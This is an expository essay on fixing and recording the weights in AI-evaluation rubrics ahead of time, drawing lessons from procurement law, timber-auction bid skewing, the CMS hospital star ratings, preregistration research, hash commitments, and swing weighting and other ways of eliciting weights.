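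| Part of the scoring | Latest time to fix it | Must bidders be told? |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and their weights | When inviting bids | Yes |
| Weights within a criterion | After the deadline for bids, on three conditions | No |
| Scoring method | Before opening the bids, unless that is demonstrably impossible | No |

The Court suspected that the Flemish committee's scale had given price more than its stated half of the weight, because price alone separated the three bids rated "high". It left it to the Belgian court to decide whether the Region had kept to its published weights.

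Weights within a criterion may be set late only if they leave the published criteria unchanged, contain nothing that could have affected how bidders prepared their bids, and don't rest on grounds likely to discriminate against a bidder. The second condition would be a useful test for late changes to an AI rubric. OpenAI's length adjustment for HealthBench would fail it, because developers who had known about the penalty could have trained their models to write shorter answers. Correcting an arithmetic error in the scoring software would usually pass.

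The judgment also suggests a compromise between publishing a rubric and sealing it. An AI evaluator could publish the criteria and weights before development and deposit the rest under seal, including the grading instructions and the rule for scaling scores, before scoring any model. Developers would know what counts, and the evaluator couldn't choose a scaling rule to favour a particular model.

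### Skewed bids in timber auctions

When buyers or sellers publish their weights, bidders can exploit them. Before the US Forest Service auctions the right to cut timber on a tract, it publishes an estimate of how much of each tree species stands there. Bidders name a price per unit for each species, and the Forest Service multiplies those prices by its estimated quantities. The highest total wins, but the winner pays for the quantities it actually removes. The estimates therefore serve as published weights, and a bidder who knows they are wrong can profit.

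In an example from *Information and Competition in U.S. Forest Service Timber Auctions* (Athey and Levin, 2001), the Forest Service estimates that a tract is half Douglas fir and half western hemlock, but a bidder's own survey suggests that it is 60 per cent fir. The first two bids in the table come from the paper, and the third shows how the bidder can use the saving.

| Bid | Price for fir | Price for hemlock | Average bid at the official 50/50 | Average payment at 60/40 |
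|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Skewed | $50 | $150 | $100 | $90 |
| Skewed and raised | $60 | $160 | $110 | $100 |

The gap between the bid and the payment is

(hemlock price − fir price) × (estimated hemlock share − actual hemlock share)

In both skewed bids this is $100 × 0.1, or $10. The third bid would beat a rival who offered $105 for each species, and the Forest Service would receive $100 per unit instead of $105.

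To find out whether bidders do this, Athey and Levin compared bids with the timber later cut in 697 open auctions held in Oregon and Washington between 1976 and 1990. Each tract had two main species. In 480 of the auctions, the Forest Service's estimate of the species mix was wrong by more than 2.5 percentage points. Winners had skewed their prices substantially in the profitable direction in 233 of these and in the unprofitable direction in 138. Where the official estimate was nearly right, the split was nearly even, at 87 to 82. This is good evidence that bidders knew something the published weights left out.

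The Forest Service lost little money from it. Winners paid about 9 per cent less than they had bid, but three quarters of that gap arose because they cut less timber than the agency had estimated. When the estimated mix was wrong by five percentage points, the gap between bid and payment grew by about $4 per thousand board feet, the unit of sale. Winning bids also rose by about $3.20, because informed bidders competed with one another, so revenue fell by only about $0.76. That loss is not statistically significant, although an earlier analysis by the same economists, which allowed for minimum prices, found a significant loss of similar size.

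Competing loggers give most of their advantage back to the seller by bidding higher. AI evaluations have no such mechanism, so if several developers exploit the same faulty weight in a rubric, all their scores rise and users get nothing in return.

Skewing may also have changed who won. In 17 per cent of the auctions, the published weights put the winning bid ahead of one that would have brought in more money at the quantities the winner cut. That would be a serious fault in a ranking, although the Forest Service could not necessarily have collected the difference, because bidders would have behaved differently under other rules.

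To limit skewing, the Forest Service has required since 1993 that the ratio of a bidder's price to the minimum price for any one species be no more than twice the ratio for the whole bid. If the two species in the example had equal minimum prices, a bidder could offer up to $200 for either, which is twice the average bid, so a bid of $50 and $150 would still be allowed. The rule mainly restrains bids on species that make up a small share of the estimate. Without it, a bidder could offer a very high price for trees of such a species that it doubts are there.

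The Forest Service could remove the weights by asking for a single lump sum, as it often does in other regions. The winner would then bear the whole risk that the tract holds less timber than expected, so bidders would offer less. Bidders' dislike of risk also limits skewing, because a bidder that skews its bid based on a wrong survey pays more than it would have on an even bid. Many winners spread their offer over both species when a bidder indifferent to risk would have concentrated it on one.

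### Hospital ratings with moving weights

The US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, has rated hospitals from one to five stars since 2016. Part of the weighting in these ratings used to change with every new dataset, as explained in YNHHSC/CORE's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating on Hospital Compare Public Input Request* (2019), a consultation document that a Yale research centre prepared for CMS.

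CMS sorted 57 measures into seven groups and fixed the groups' weights in advance. Mortality, readmission, safety and patient experience each counted for 22 per cent, and three process-of-care groups counted for 4 per cent each. Within each group, CMS set the weights with a latent variable model, which is based on the assumption that one hidden quality drives all the group's measures. The model produces a "loading" for each measure, which acts as its weight. A measure's loading rises when it correlates with the others and when it covers many patients. CMS re-estimated the loadings for every release.

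In May 2018, hospitals received a private preview of the ratings due in July. According to Chicago Booth's *A Problem with Hospital Ratings*, Rush University Medical Center in Chicago had fallen from five stars to three, although its results had improved in many areas. Rush's staff rebuilt the model to find out why. The Journal of AHIMA, a health-records magazine, reports that they found a single measure, a composite of patient-safety problems called PSI-90, had accounted for about 98 per cent of the safety score. If that is right, it made up more than 21 per cent of a hospital's overall score, about as much as all the mortality measures combined. In the new release, complications after hip and knee replacements replaced it as the dominant measure, though far fewer patients have those operations.

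Dan Adelman of Chicago Booth pointed out that when weights move this much, a hospital can improve on every measure and still lose stars. Suppose a hospital scores 1.0 on PSI-90 and −1.0 on hip and knee complications, where 0 is average and higher is better. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its safety score is 0.80. The next year it improves to 1.1 and −0.9, but the weights swap, and its safety score falls to −0.70. Adelman compares the system to a teacher who announces the weights for tests and papers after the semester is over.

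Rush stood to regain stars, and CMS disputed its findings, according to Hospital Peer Review's *Medical Center Says CMS Star Ratings Miscalculated*. But the consultation document supports Rush's main points. It gives PSI-90 a historical loading above 0.90, while no other safety measure's loading exceeded 0.20, and it shows that an unusually large number of hospitals' ratings changed by two or more stars in July 2018.

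| Releases compared | Hospitals | Moved by two or more stars | Share (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 and July 2017 | 3,556 | 30 | 0.8 |
| July 2017 and December 2017 | 3,600 | 69 | 1.9 |
| December 2017 and July 2018 | 3,630 | 152 | 4.2 |

The weights don't explain all 152 moves. CMS had also updated PSI-90, added and dropped other measures, and brought in new patient data.

CMS withheld the July ratings and released new ones the following February, after changing how the model handled some safety measures. PSI-90 dominated again, and Rush received four stars. The system was meant to spare officials from choosing weights. CMS gave general reasons for revising it, but officials had already calculated provisional ratings and heard complaints from hospitals that had seen theirs.

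The model had always involved human choices. YNHHSC/CORE used the same February 2019 data to test two ways of accounting for the number of patients behind each measure.

| Safety measure | Loading using patient volume | Loading using the logarithm of volume |
|---|---|---|
| PSI-90 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Hip and knee complications | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Bloodstream infections from central lines | 0.01 | 0.53 |
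| MRSA infections | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Both versions are statistically defensible, but the choice between them determines whether PSI-90 dominates the group or hardly counts. Promising in advance to derive weights from data therefore constrains an evaluator very little unless the promise also covers such details.

### The change to preset weights

In December 2020, CMS replaced the model with a simple average of the measures in each group, in *CY 2021 Medicare Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System and Ambulatory Surgical Center* (2020). CMS wanted equal weights that hospitals "can better anticipate". The first ratings under the new method came out in April 2021, according to the AAMC, which represents American medical schools and teaching hospitals. *Star Ratings Use Standardized Weighting of Measures* (2021) lists the new group weights as 22 per cent for each of the four main groups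 and 12 per cent for timely and effective care.

With eight safety measures, as in 2019, each now counts for 2.75 per cent of the total. If a hospital reports only three, each counts for 7.3 per cent. Missing data therefore still change the weights, but hospitals can calculate the effect in advance.

The consultation document had listed two drawbacks of preset weights. People might find it difficult to agree on them, and someone would have to revise them whenever measures were added or removed, whereas the model adjusted automatically. Equal weights within each group let CMS avoid arguing over individual measures.

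CMS also considered two alternatives to a single set of fixed weights for the latest data:

- Averaging each hospital's new score equally with its previous one would have cut the large moves in July 2018 from 152 to 15. Advisory groups of patients, hospital leaders and technical experts all opposed this, because they wanted ratings based on current data.
- Letting each user rate the seven groups as very, somewhat or not very important would have produced about 2,200 possible weightings. Hospitals would then have had no single formula to work towards, which might discourage tuning but would also make the ratings less useful for improving care.

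Preset weights made the hospital ratings more predictable. But CMS still assigns stars by comparing hospitals' scores with one another, so a hospital can lose a star because others improved.

Like any weighted sum, the new method also let hospitals offset poor safety with strong scores elsewhere. CMS (2025) announced that hospitals in the lowest quarter for safety could no longer receive five stars, and that in later years they would automatically lose one star. Mondaq's *CMS Updates Pay Price Rules and Adds New Quality Steps for 2026* reports CMS's estimates, based on 2024 data, that the cap would have lowered the ratings of 14 of 2,847 hospitals and the automatic loss would have lowered the ratings of 459. CMS therefore knew which hospitals the rules would have hurt in 2024, but it announced the rules before the ratings they would govern, so hospitals had some time to respond.

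### How far the lessons carry over to AI

The timber case shows that bidders can exploit errors in weights set early, and the hospital case shows that weights determined by the data can be unstable. Neither case shows what would have happened under the opposite policy, and AI models differ from timber tracts and hospitals in ways that affect both risks.

Fixed weights are probably easier for AI developers to exploit than for timber companies. A timber company gets one chance to win each tract, and surveying the tract costs about $3,800. A developer with a published rubric can score thousands of answers against it during training and keep whatever scores well.

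Errors in the weights are also harder to detect in a rubric. The Forest Service measures the trees after loggers cut them, so Athey and Levin could tell good estimates from bad ones. An AI evaluator can similarly use records of real use to check a weight that stands for how often a situation arises, but a weight that expresses how much safety matters relative to accuracy has no true value to check it against.

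Re-estimating weights from each new dataset looks even less attractive for AI evaluations. CMS had results from about 3,600 hospitals, and the loadings still depended heavily on technical choices. Many AI evaluations compare about a dozen models, so correlations between criteria would be much noisier, and one unusual model could shift them.

Bidders for public contracts can also go to court, a means of enforcement that AI evaluation generally lacks. TNS Dimarso could ask judges to annul the Flemish contract, and the judges could compare what the committee had done with the published 50/50 weighting. A developer who suspects that an evaluator changed the weights can usually only complain, and nobody can check the complaint without a dated record of the original rubric.

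## Preregistering metrics and recording the reasons for weights

Medical researchers and psychologists make dated records of this kind by preregistering their studies. Before they collect data, they write down their hypotheses, measures and planned analysis, and file the plan with a registry such as the Open Science Framework, which records the date. They can keep the plan private until they publish. Readers can then compare the finished study with the plan and see whether each choice came before or after the results.

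Researchers who preregister a plan may still explore the data or correct the plan if it is poor, as long as they report the change. A ranking that uses the registered weights is a test of a rule fixed in advance. Rankings that use weights chosen later may still be worth publishing, but only as exploration.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a result can depend on the choice of metric. Suppose researchers want to predict how often people will repost a social media post. A model that predicts only whether a post will reach ten reposts can be right almost 100 per cent of the time, because very few posts do, while one that predicts the number of reposts explains about 35 per cent of the variation. Researchers who see both figures will be tempted to publish the first.

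### A plan in two phases

Preregistration forms designed for psychology experiments don't suit machine learning well, because researchers often can't say what kind of model they will use until they have trained several. Hofman and colleagues therefore divide the plan into two phases. Researchers complete the first before any training, and the second after they have settled on a final model but before they open the test data, the examples set aside to measure the model's performance.

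| Phase | What the researchers write down |
|---|---|
| A, before training | The research question; the outcome to predict and how they will measure it; the input variables; how they will construct the training and test data; any filtering; the metrics, with thresholds; the simpler methods they will compare against |
| B, before opening the test data | The prediction method; training details such as random seeds; whether they have already accessed the test data; secondary analyses; any changes to the answers in phase A |

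The metrics belong in phase A because researchers who have seen training results could pick whichever metric makes the model look best. The last item in phase B is for recording and dating any later changes to the plan. In the worked example, which predicts who survived the Titanic disaster, the researcher uses this item to report dropping the variables sex and age.

An evaluator who scores other people's models could complete phase A before development starts and phase B after developers submit their models but before scoring. The evaluator would have to add the weights and the aggregation rule to phase A, since the template covers metrics and thresholds but not weights.

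The preregistration form should include thresholds. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) re-scored the stored outputs of AI systems, mainly ones that extract facts from documents, under different scoring choices. They found thirteen cases in which two systems swapped places, ten of which came from changing how the evaluator sets the threshold for accepting a prediction. They recommend fixing and stating the scoring function, the version of the answer key, the threshold, the output format and the language of the prompts.

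### Six researchers try the template

Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students in machine learning use the template in 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome measures and 24 possible predictors. They received the training data in advance with the outcome columns shuffled, so they could study each variable but couldn't see which predictors worked.

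Several students found it hard to commit to an exact plan, and the researchers had to remind them to settle their variables and data transformations before training. Some named a standard metric without specifying how they would average it across classes, and one specified this in phase B. Another student registered a plan to replace missing values with the mean, and later decided that the most common value would work better, but kept to the plan. So the template did constrain people, and this student thought it made the analysis slightly worse.

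The researchers then asked what the students would do if the model did worse than expected on the test data. Three would have kept to the plan. The other three described adjusting the model and testing it again, even though they had shortly before used a protocol designed to prevent this. Retesting would make the final figure too optimistic unless they reported every attempt.

Five of the six saw value in preregistration, but one pointed out that a determined researcher could register a plan and then depart from it unnoticed. Another observed that outsiders can't tell which data a researcher used, and suggested logging each step automatically. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post about the protocol she helped design, Jessica Hullman concedes that "it's still an honor system".

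The sessions had only six students and no comparison group, so they show where people struggle with the template but can't show that it makes results more accurate. Hidden deviations are less of a worry for weights than for training data, because anyone can recalculate the totals with the registered weights if the evaluator publishes the score on each criterion.

### Proposals and practice in AI research

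Preregistration reached AI research late. For *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) searched the main archive of papers on language technology and found four that mentioned preregistration. They proposed a list of questions for researchers to answer in advance, such as how they will measure the quality of a system's output and how they will analyse the results. For studies in which people judge a system's errors, they added questions about how many judges will take part, whether the judges have training, and how the researchers will check whether the judges agree. An evaluator who uses a rubric needs to answer the same questions.

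Van Miltenburg and colleagues also favour registered reports, in which reviewers assess a plan before the work begins and the journal promises to publish the results whatever they are. Workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tried this in 2020 and 2021. Hofman and colleagues consider registered reports harder to organise than plain preregistration because every plan needs qualified reviewers, not just someone to timestamp it.

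By 2026, there were proposals specifically for AI evaluations. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a six-phase protocol. The evaluator registers the goals, design and project plan at the end of the third phase, before collecting data, and explains any deviations in the final report. The evaluator can register publicly or with a trusted third party. Public registration makes it riskier to "preregister" a study that has already taken place, because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan. Carro and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2024 that it preregisters evaluations.

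*Best Practice* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations. The network's members are nine countries, including the United States, Japan and Kenya, and the European Union. Under the definition in the paper's glossary, the evaluator approves the experiments and even draft reports of the results before starting to set up the model for testing.

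The same guidance allows evaluators to refine a rubric after seeing early outputs if they record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. Under the guidance, they should make these changes using different test items from those used for the final scores. The suggested starting point is to use 70 to 80 per cent of the items for adjustments and the rest for the final evaluation.

Splitting the items stops an evaluator from fitting the rubric to the quirks of particular questions. But it does little to prevent favouritism, because a model that scores well on accuracy in the first set will probably do so in the second. An evaluator who raises the accuracy weight after seeing the first set therefore has a good idea of which models will benefit. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to adjust the weights using different models from those in the final ranking.

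The network's document builds on draft guidance from NIST. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft groups its practices into three stages: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, refers to numbered practices on designing the protocol, sharing data and qualifying claims. An evaluator who follows the stages in order decides on the purpose before the method, as preregistration requires. But the guidance is voluntary, and the evaluator has no proof of having followed that order without also lodging a dated plan.

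Some studies already do this, with varying strictness. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), which describes a system that generates personalised content, treated its pilot cases as diagnostic only. Before the formal run, it fixed the dataset, evaluator, scoring rules and stopping conditions. It also limited the number of changes to the system and kept every failed attempt. After revealing the formal dataset, it could not tune a later version on those cases and present them again as an independent test.

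*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, followed a plan registered on the Open Science Framework and lists its deviations from it. The paper says the registry timestamped the plan before the manuscript was posted, but that doesn't by itself show that the plan preceded the results. An evaluator who registers weights should therefore also state when anyone on the team first saw a score.

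Most published evaluations lack much simpler documentation. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. About 96 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result, and the median benchmark had 10.7 per cent of the documentation they looked for. Their reporting framework includes preregistration, but their platform collects only what evaluators have already published, so it leaves commitments made before a run to separate registries.

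### Evidence from medicine and economics

Nobody has tested whether preregistering weights makes AI rankings more accurate, so the evidence has to come from other fields, such as medicine. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They compared trials published before 2000 with later ones, whose investigators had registered their primary outcome, the result that the trial was mainly designed to test.

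| Trials published | Number | Found a significant benefit on the primary outcome | Share (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 30 | 17 | 57 |
| From 2000 | 25 | 2 | 8 |

Choosing the primary outcome after seeing the results is an extreme form of post hoc weighting, because it gives one outcome all the weight. Kaplan and Irvin found a sign that this had happened in the earlier trials. Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on an outcome related to heart disease other than the primary one. If those investigators had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards, the later success rate might have been similar to the earlier one.

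The comparison can't isolate the effect of registration from other changes around 2000. Standard treatment for heart disease had improved, which left less room for a new drug to help, and researchers may have found the most effective treatments first. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out two other explanations, since the share of trials that used a placebo had not changed and industry funding made no difference to the chance of a positive result.

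A study of economics trials suggests that the detail of the plan matters more than registration itself. Abel Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. They looked for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one passes the threshold for statistical significance. When many researchers do this, an unusually large number of results fall just past the threshold. The extent of p-hacking did not differ meaningfully between registered and unregistered trials, but registered trials with a complete analysis plan showed less of it.

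Brodeur and colleagues could not assign plans at random, so the economists who wrote full plans may have been more careful to begin with. The result still makes sense, because a registration that names only a topic and an outcome leaves most of the analysis open. Similarly, an evaluator who registers only "accuracy, safety and brevity" can still make either model A or model B win.

Even a detailed plan helps only if somebody compares it with the final report. In PLOS Blogs' *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap*, Hilda Bastian describes how Aline Claesen and colleagues checked the first 27 studies to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only three had either followed their plan completely or reported every deviation. Fourteen included unplanned analyses, and only three of those disclosed it. Five left out results they had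 planned to report, and two of those disclosed it. Some of the deviations were trivial, but a reader who trusted the badge would also have missed the serious ones.

Bastian also reports a worry that a researcher who registers one analysis may feel obliged to report only that one, even when other reasonable analyses would give a different answer. An evaluator who publishes only the ranking from the registered weights would make the same mistake. Evaluators can avoid this by registering some alternative weightings along with the main one.

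### A record of the weights

A registered list of weights lets outsiders detect a change, but without the reasons they can't judge whether the weights suit the purpose or whether a proposed correction is fair. The table shows a short record for an invented case in which a hospital pharmacy chooses a chatbot.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Choose one chatbot to answer patients' questions about their medicines |
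| Criteria | Accuracy: share of factual claims that match the pharmacy's reference book. Safety: share of necessary warnings given. Brevity: length of the answer |
| Score ranges | 0 to 1 for each. Brevity scores 1 at 150 words or fewer and 0 at 500 or more, with a straight line between |
| Weights | Accuracy 0.6, safety 0.3, brevity 0.1 |
| Aggregation rule | Weighted sum for each question, then a plain average over 200 questions. If the judge gives no verdict, a pharmacist decides |
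| Judge | One named version of a language model, with the attached instructions |
| Reason and evidence for accuracy | Wrong facts defeat the purpose of the service. They caused 31 of the last 50 complaints about the telephone line |
| Reason and evidence for safety | Patients may not know which warnings to ask for. Missing warnings caused 14 complaints |
| Reason and evidence for brevity | Patients stop reading long answers. Length caused 5 complaints |
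| Dissent | One of five panel members would use 0.5/0.4/0.1, because missing warnings are rarer than wrong facts but do more harm |
| Alternatives to be tested | 0.5/0.4/0.1. The panel will name a winner only if the same model leads under both weightings |
| Disclosure date | Criteria on 1 March 2027. Weights on 1 October 2027, after the last score |
| Grounds for amendment | A criterion that the judge can't apply, or evidence that high-scoring answers are dangerous. A surprising winner is not a ground |

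The entries for reasons and evidence show this rubric's weak point. The complaint shares of 62, 28 and 10 per cent are close to the weights, but they measure how often something goes wrong, not how much harm it does, which is the dissenting member's objection. Because the weights also act as exchange rates, the panel should check that it would accept a loss of 0.02 in safety for a gain of 0.01 in accuracy. If it wouldn't, the complaint figures don't justify the weights.

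The fixed limits of 150 and 500 words keep a chatbot's brevity score from depending on which other chatbots entered.

The panel should also look for criteria that overlap. In *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), a study of how rubrics fail, experts found redundant criteria in about a quarter of rubrics, whether people or software had written them. If the pharmacy's safety criterion included a warning about the maximum dose and its accuracy criterion also covered that dose, the same fact would count twice. The panel should then record the combined weight or remove one of the two.

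Suppose the two finalists score the same as models A and B in the earlier example. A leads by 0.005 under the main weights and B leads by 0.035 under the alternative, so the pharmacy has no clear winner. It could choose on price or run another test. Without the record, it could have announced A as the winner without mentioning the alternative weights. Using a dissenting member's weights as the alternative also prevents the panel from testing only changes too small to matter.

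This kind of rule sometimes declares a tie between models that really differ. Lu and colleagues use a similar rule, which declares a tie when the listed scoring methods disagree. Among translation systems, it declared a tie in all 14 reversals caused by a change of scoring method. But 66 per cent of the ties it declared for German to English were false, as were 88 per cent for Chinese to English. Using a single scoring method produced similar rates of false ties. On a fact-extraction task, the rule declared a tie in only 3 of 13 reversals. Lu and colleagues chose one of the margins for this analysis after freezing their plan, and they label the result exploratory.

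### Rules for amending the record

An evaluator will sometimes have to correct a fault in a rubric, and should record the procedure for doing so in advance. The right procedure depends on what developers and the evaluator know when the fault is discovered.

| When the evaluator finds the fault | Rubric used for the main ranking | What else the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Before developers learn the rubric | Amended | Keeps the old version and the reason for the change |
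| After disclosure, before anyone sees scores | Amended | Tells all developers at once and gives them time to respond |
| After seeing some scores | Original | Publishes the amended ranking beside it, marked as late |
| Between rounds | Amended in the next round | Re-scores older models so that readers can compare rounds |

Correcting a mistake in the scoring software restores the registered rule instead of changing it, so the evaluator can correct the main ranking at any time but should also publish the uncorrected figures. If the original rubric rewards dangerous answers, the evaluator may have to withdraw the ranking, because people might rely on it even with a note beside it.

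Someone who knows which model would gain from an amendment can't easily judge it on its merits. The evaluator can instead describe the fault to an independent reviewer, with sample answers but no model names or total scores. The reviewer should also ask the evaluator to search every model's results for faults in the same way, including the good results.

Each amendment needs an entry stating what changed, why, and how it affected the results, as the international network recommends for changes to a rubric. The network also suggests three-part version numbers, in which the first part changes only when the evaluation's design does. A change of weights should count as a change of design.

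A complete log can still be hard to use. Lu and colleagues published 147 dated amendments and a sheet that summarises each in a line. Few readers will go through that many, but if each entry includes the amendment's effect on the ranking, readers can find the few that changed it.

### Sealing the weights with a hash

The pharmacy in the example wants to keep its weights secret until October and still prove that it chose them before scoring. It could leave a copy with a third party, but would have to trust that party not to leak it. A hash commitment removes the need for that trust. A hash function is a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody has published a practical way to find two files that give the same string.

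1. The evaluator writes the complete record, with the weights, in one file.
2. A computer generates a long random number, called a salt, and the evaluator adds it to the end of the file.
3. The evaluator runs SHA-256 on the file and gets the hash.
4. The evaluator publishes the hash where somebody else controls the date, such as a public registry, and keeps the file secret.
5. After scoring, the evaluator publishes the file, including the salt.
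6. Anyone can run SHA-256 on the file and check that the result matches the published hash.

The salt is necessary because there are few plausible sets of weights. If three weights are positive multiples of 0.05 that add up to 1, there are 171 possibilities. With multiples of 0.01 there are 4,851, and with five criteria instead of three there are about 3.8 million. Without a salt, a developer who knew the rest of the record, perhaps because the evaluator used a standard form, could hash it with each possible set of weights until the result matched the published hash. An ordinary laptop could try them all within minutes.

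With a salt of 256 random bits, the developer would also have to guess a number with up to 78 digits, which no computer can do by trial and error. The evaluator must keep the salt secret until the end, since a developer who had it could again try the 171 possibilities. The salt also has to be random, because a date or the name of the hospital would be easy to guess. The evaluator needs a safe backup of the exact file, since losing the salt or changing the formatting would make the hash impossible to match.

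A matching hash proves that the file existed in this form when the evaluator published the hash. It doesn't prove that the evaluator had seen no scores by then, or that nobody told a favoured developer the weights. It also doesn't prove that the evaluator used those weights, which outsiders can check only if they have the score on each criterion and can recalculate the totals. The evaluator can also still change anything the file leaves out, such as the scaling or the judge if the file contains only the weights.

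An evaluator could also cheat by publishing hashes of several sets of weights in different places, then revealing only the set that favours a preferred model. Van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that researchers can do the same with multiple preregistrations. To prevent this, the evaluator should announce in advance a single place for the hash and allow only one per round. If the evaluator does not reveal the matching weights by the disclosure date, readers should treat the weights as chosen after the results.

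## How stakeholders can agree on weights before seeing results

A panel has to agree on its weights before it can use a hash to prove when it settled them. Suppose the developers of models A and B both sit on the panel. Once the scores are out, each has a reason to insist on weights that make its own model win. Before development starts, neither can be sure which weights will help its model, so each has less reason to resist arguments about what users need.

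Agreeing on weights before seeing results resembles the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls in which people choose principles of justice for a society without knowing what position they will hold in it. Stakeholders in an AI evaluation know more about their position, since a developer known for fast models can expect to benefit from a rubric that rewards speed. A patients' group on the panel knows less about which product a weighting favours, and probably has less reason to care.

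### Choosing without knowing who benefits

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, tested whether the veil changes the rules that people choose for an AI system. They recruited 2,508 people online in the United Kingdom to play a tree-harvesting game in groups of four. The fields in each group ranged from sparse to dense, and an AI assistant helped some of the players. Participants chose whether the assistant should help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players with dense fields. Some participants, picked at random, had to choose before learning which field was theirs. The researchers told participants that they would receive a bonus that grew with their own harvest.

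| Study | Participants | Version of the game | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Basic, preregistered | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Played in real time, preregistered | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means that if half the informed participants chose to help the worst-off, about 72 per cent of those behind the veil would do so. The two large studies are more reliable than the first, whose odds ratio of 9.3 has a confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6.

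After the game, Weidinger and colleagues gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In study 2, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off and would now lose by it, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of the others. But among people who had chosen the largest total harvest and would now lose by it, the figures were 29 and 33 per cent. The veil made people more likely to keep their choice only if they had chosen to help the worst-off, so an evaluator can't assume that developers who agree to weights early will stand by them after losing.

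The experiments also provide little evidence about negotiation. Each participant decided alone between two principles, with at most a few pounds at stake, and the other players were bots in every study. A panel has to agree on numerical weights together. Study 5 suggests that the panel should also discuss those weights in words, because the effect disappeared when participants saw charts of the outcomes without a description of each principle. But that study was small and may have missed a modest effect.

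### Swing weighting

A panel may agree that accuracy is more important than speed but disagree about how much speed to give up for a little more accuracy. In swing weighting, panel members make this trade-off concrete by comparing specific improvements in accuracy and speed.

1. The panel states a worst and a best plausible level for each criterion.
2. It imagines a model at the worst level on everything, picks the one improvement from worst to best that it would want most, and gives that improvement 100 points.
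3. It gives every other improvement points in proportion.
4. It divides each number by the total to get the weights.

| Criterion | Worst level | Best level | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% of answers correct | 95% | 100 | 0.5 |
| Harmful advice | 5% of answers | 1% | 80 | 0.4 |
| Delay | 10 seconds | 1 second | 20 | 0.1 |

The evaluator then converts each result to a score between 0 and 1:

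score = (model's level − worst level) ÷ (best level − worst level)

Gaining one percentage point of accuracy is therefore worth 0.5 ÷ 25, or 0.02, and cutting harmful advice by one percentage point is worth 0.4 ÷ 4, or 0.10. If the panel wouldn't give up five percentage points of accuracy to cut harmful advice by one, it should change the weights.

These weights lose their meaning if the evaluator later changes the ranges. Suppose the models entered all have an accuracy between 85 and 90 per cent, while their rates of harmful advice still run from 5 to 1 per cent. Model C is 90 per cent accurate and gives harmful advice in 3 per cent of answers. Model D is equally fast, but it is 85 per cent accurate and gives harmful advice in 1 per cent of answers. On the panel's ranges, C scores 0.10 more for accuracy and D scores 0.20 more for safety, so D wins by 0.10.

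If the evaluator instead gives 0 to the least accurate entrant and 1 to the most accurate, C's lead in accuracy is worth the full 0.5 and C wins by 0.30. The weights are still 0.5/0.4/0.1, but accuracy now counts five times as much as the panel intended. To keep the panel's judgement on the narrower range, the accuracy improvement should get only 20 points, which makes the weights 0.17/0.67/0.17. (This assumes that each point of accuracy is equally valuable across the range.)

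The panel therefore has to fix the ranges along with the weights, which is harder before the models exist. It also needs a rule for models that score above a range, such as one that reaches 97 per cent when the range ends at 95. Capping the score at 1 gives developers no reason to go beyond 95 per cent, while extending the scale keeps each extra percentage point worth the same but lets scores exceed 1.

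Swing weighting also has a known fault. In experiments that Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber published in 1993, people adjusted their weights too little when the ranges changed. A panel can check for this by repeating the exercise with a narrower range and comparing the exchange rates.

### Other ways to collect weights

The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, asks people to compare two criteria at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose a panel member rates accuracy 2 against safety and 5 against speed, and rates safety 4 against speed. For each criterion, the method multiplies its ratios to all the criteria, including 1 for itself, and takes the cube root because there are three:

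accuracy: ∛(1 × 2 × 5) = 2.15

safety: ∛(½ × 1 × 4) = 1.26

speed: ∛(⅕ × ¼ × 1) = 0.37

Dividing by the sum gives weights of 0.57, 0.33 and 0.10. The answers are slightly inconsistent, because ratios of 2 and 4 imply a third ratio of 8, but the member said 5. The method measures this inconsistency with a consistency ratio, which is 0.02 here. Saaty's rule of thumb accepts anything up to 0.10. The other methods have no built-in check like this, although consistent answers can still be bad.

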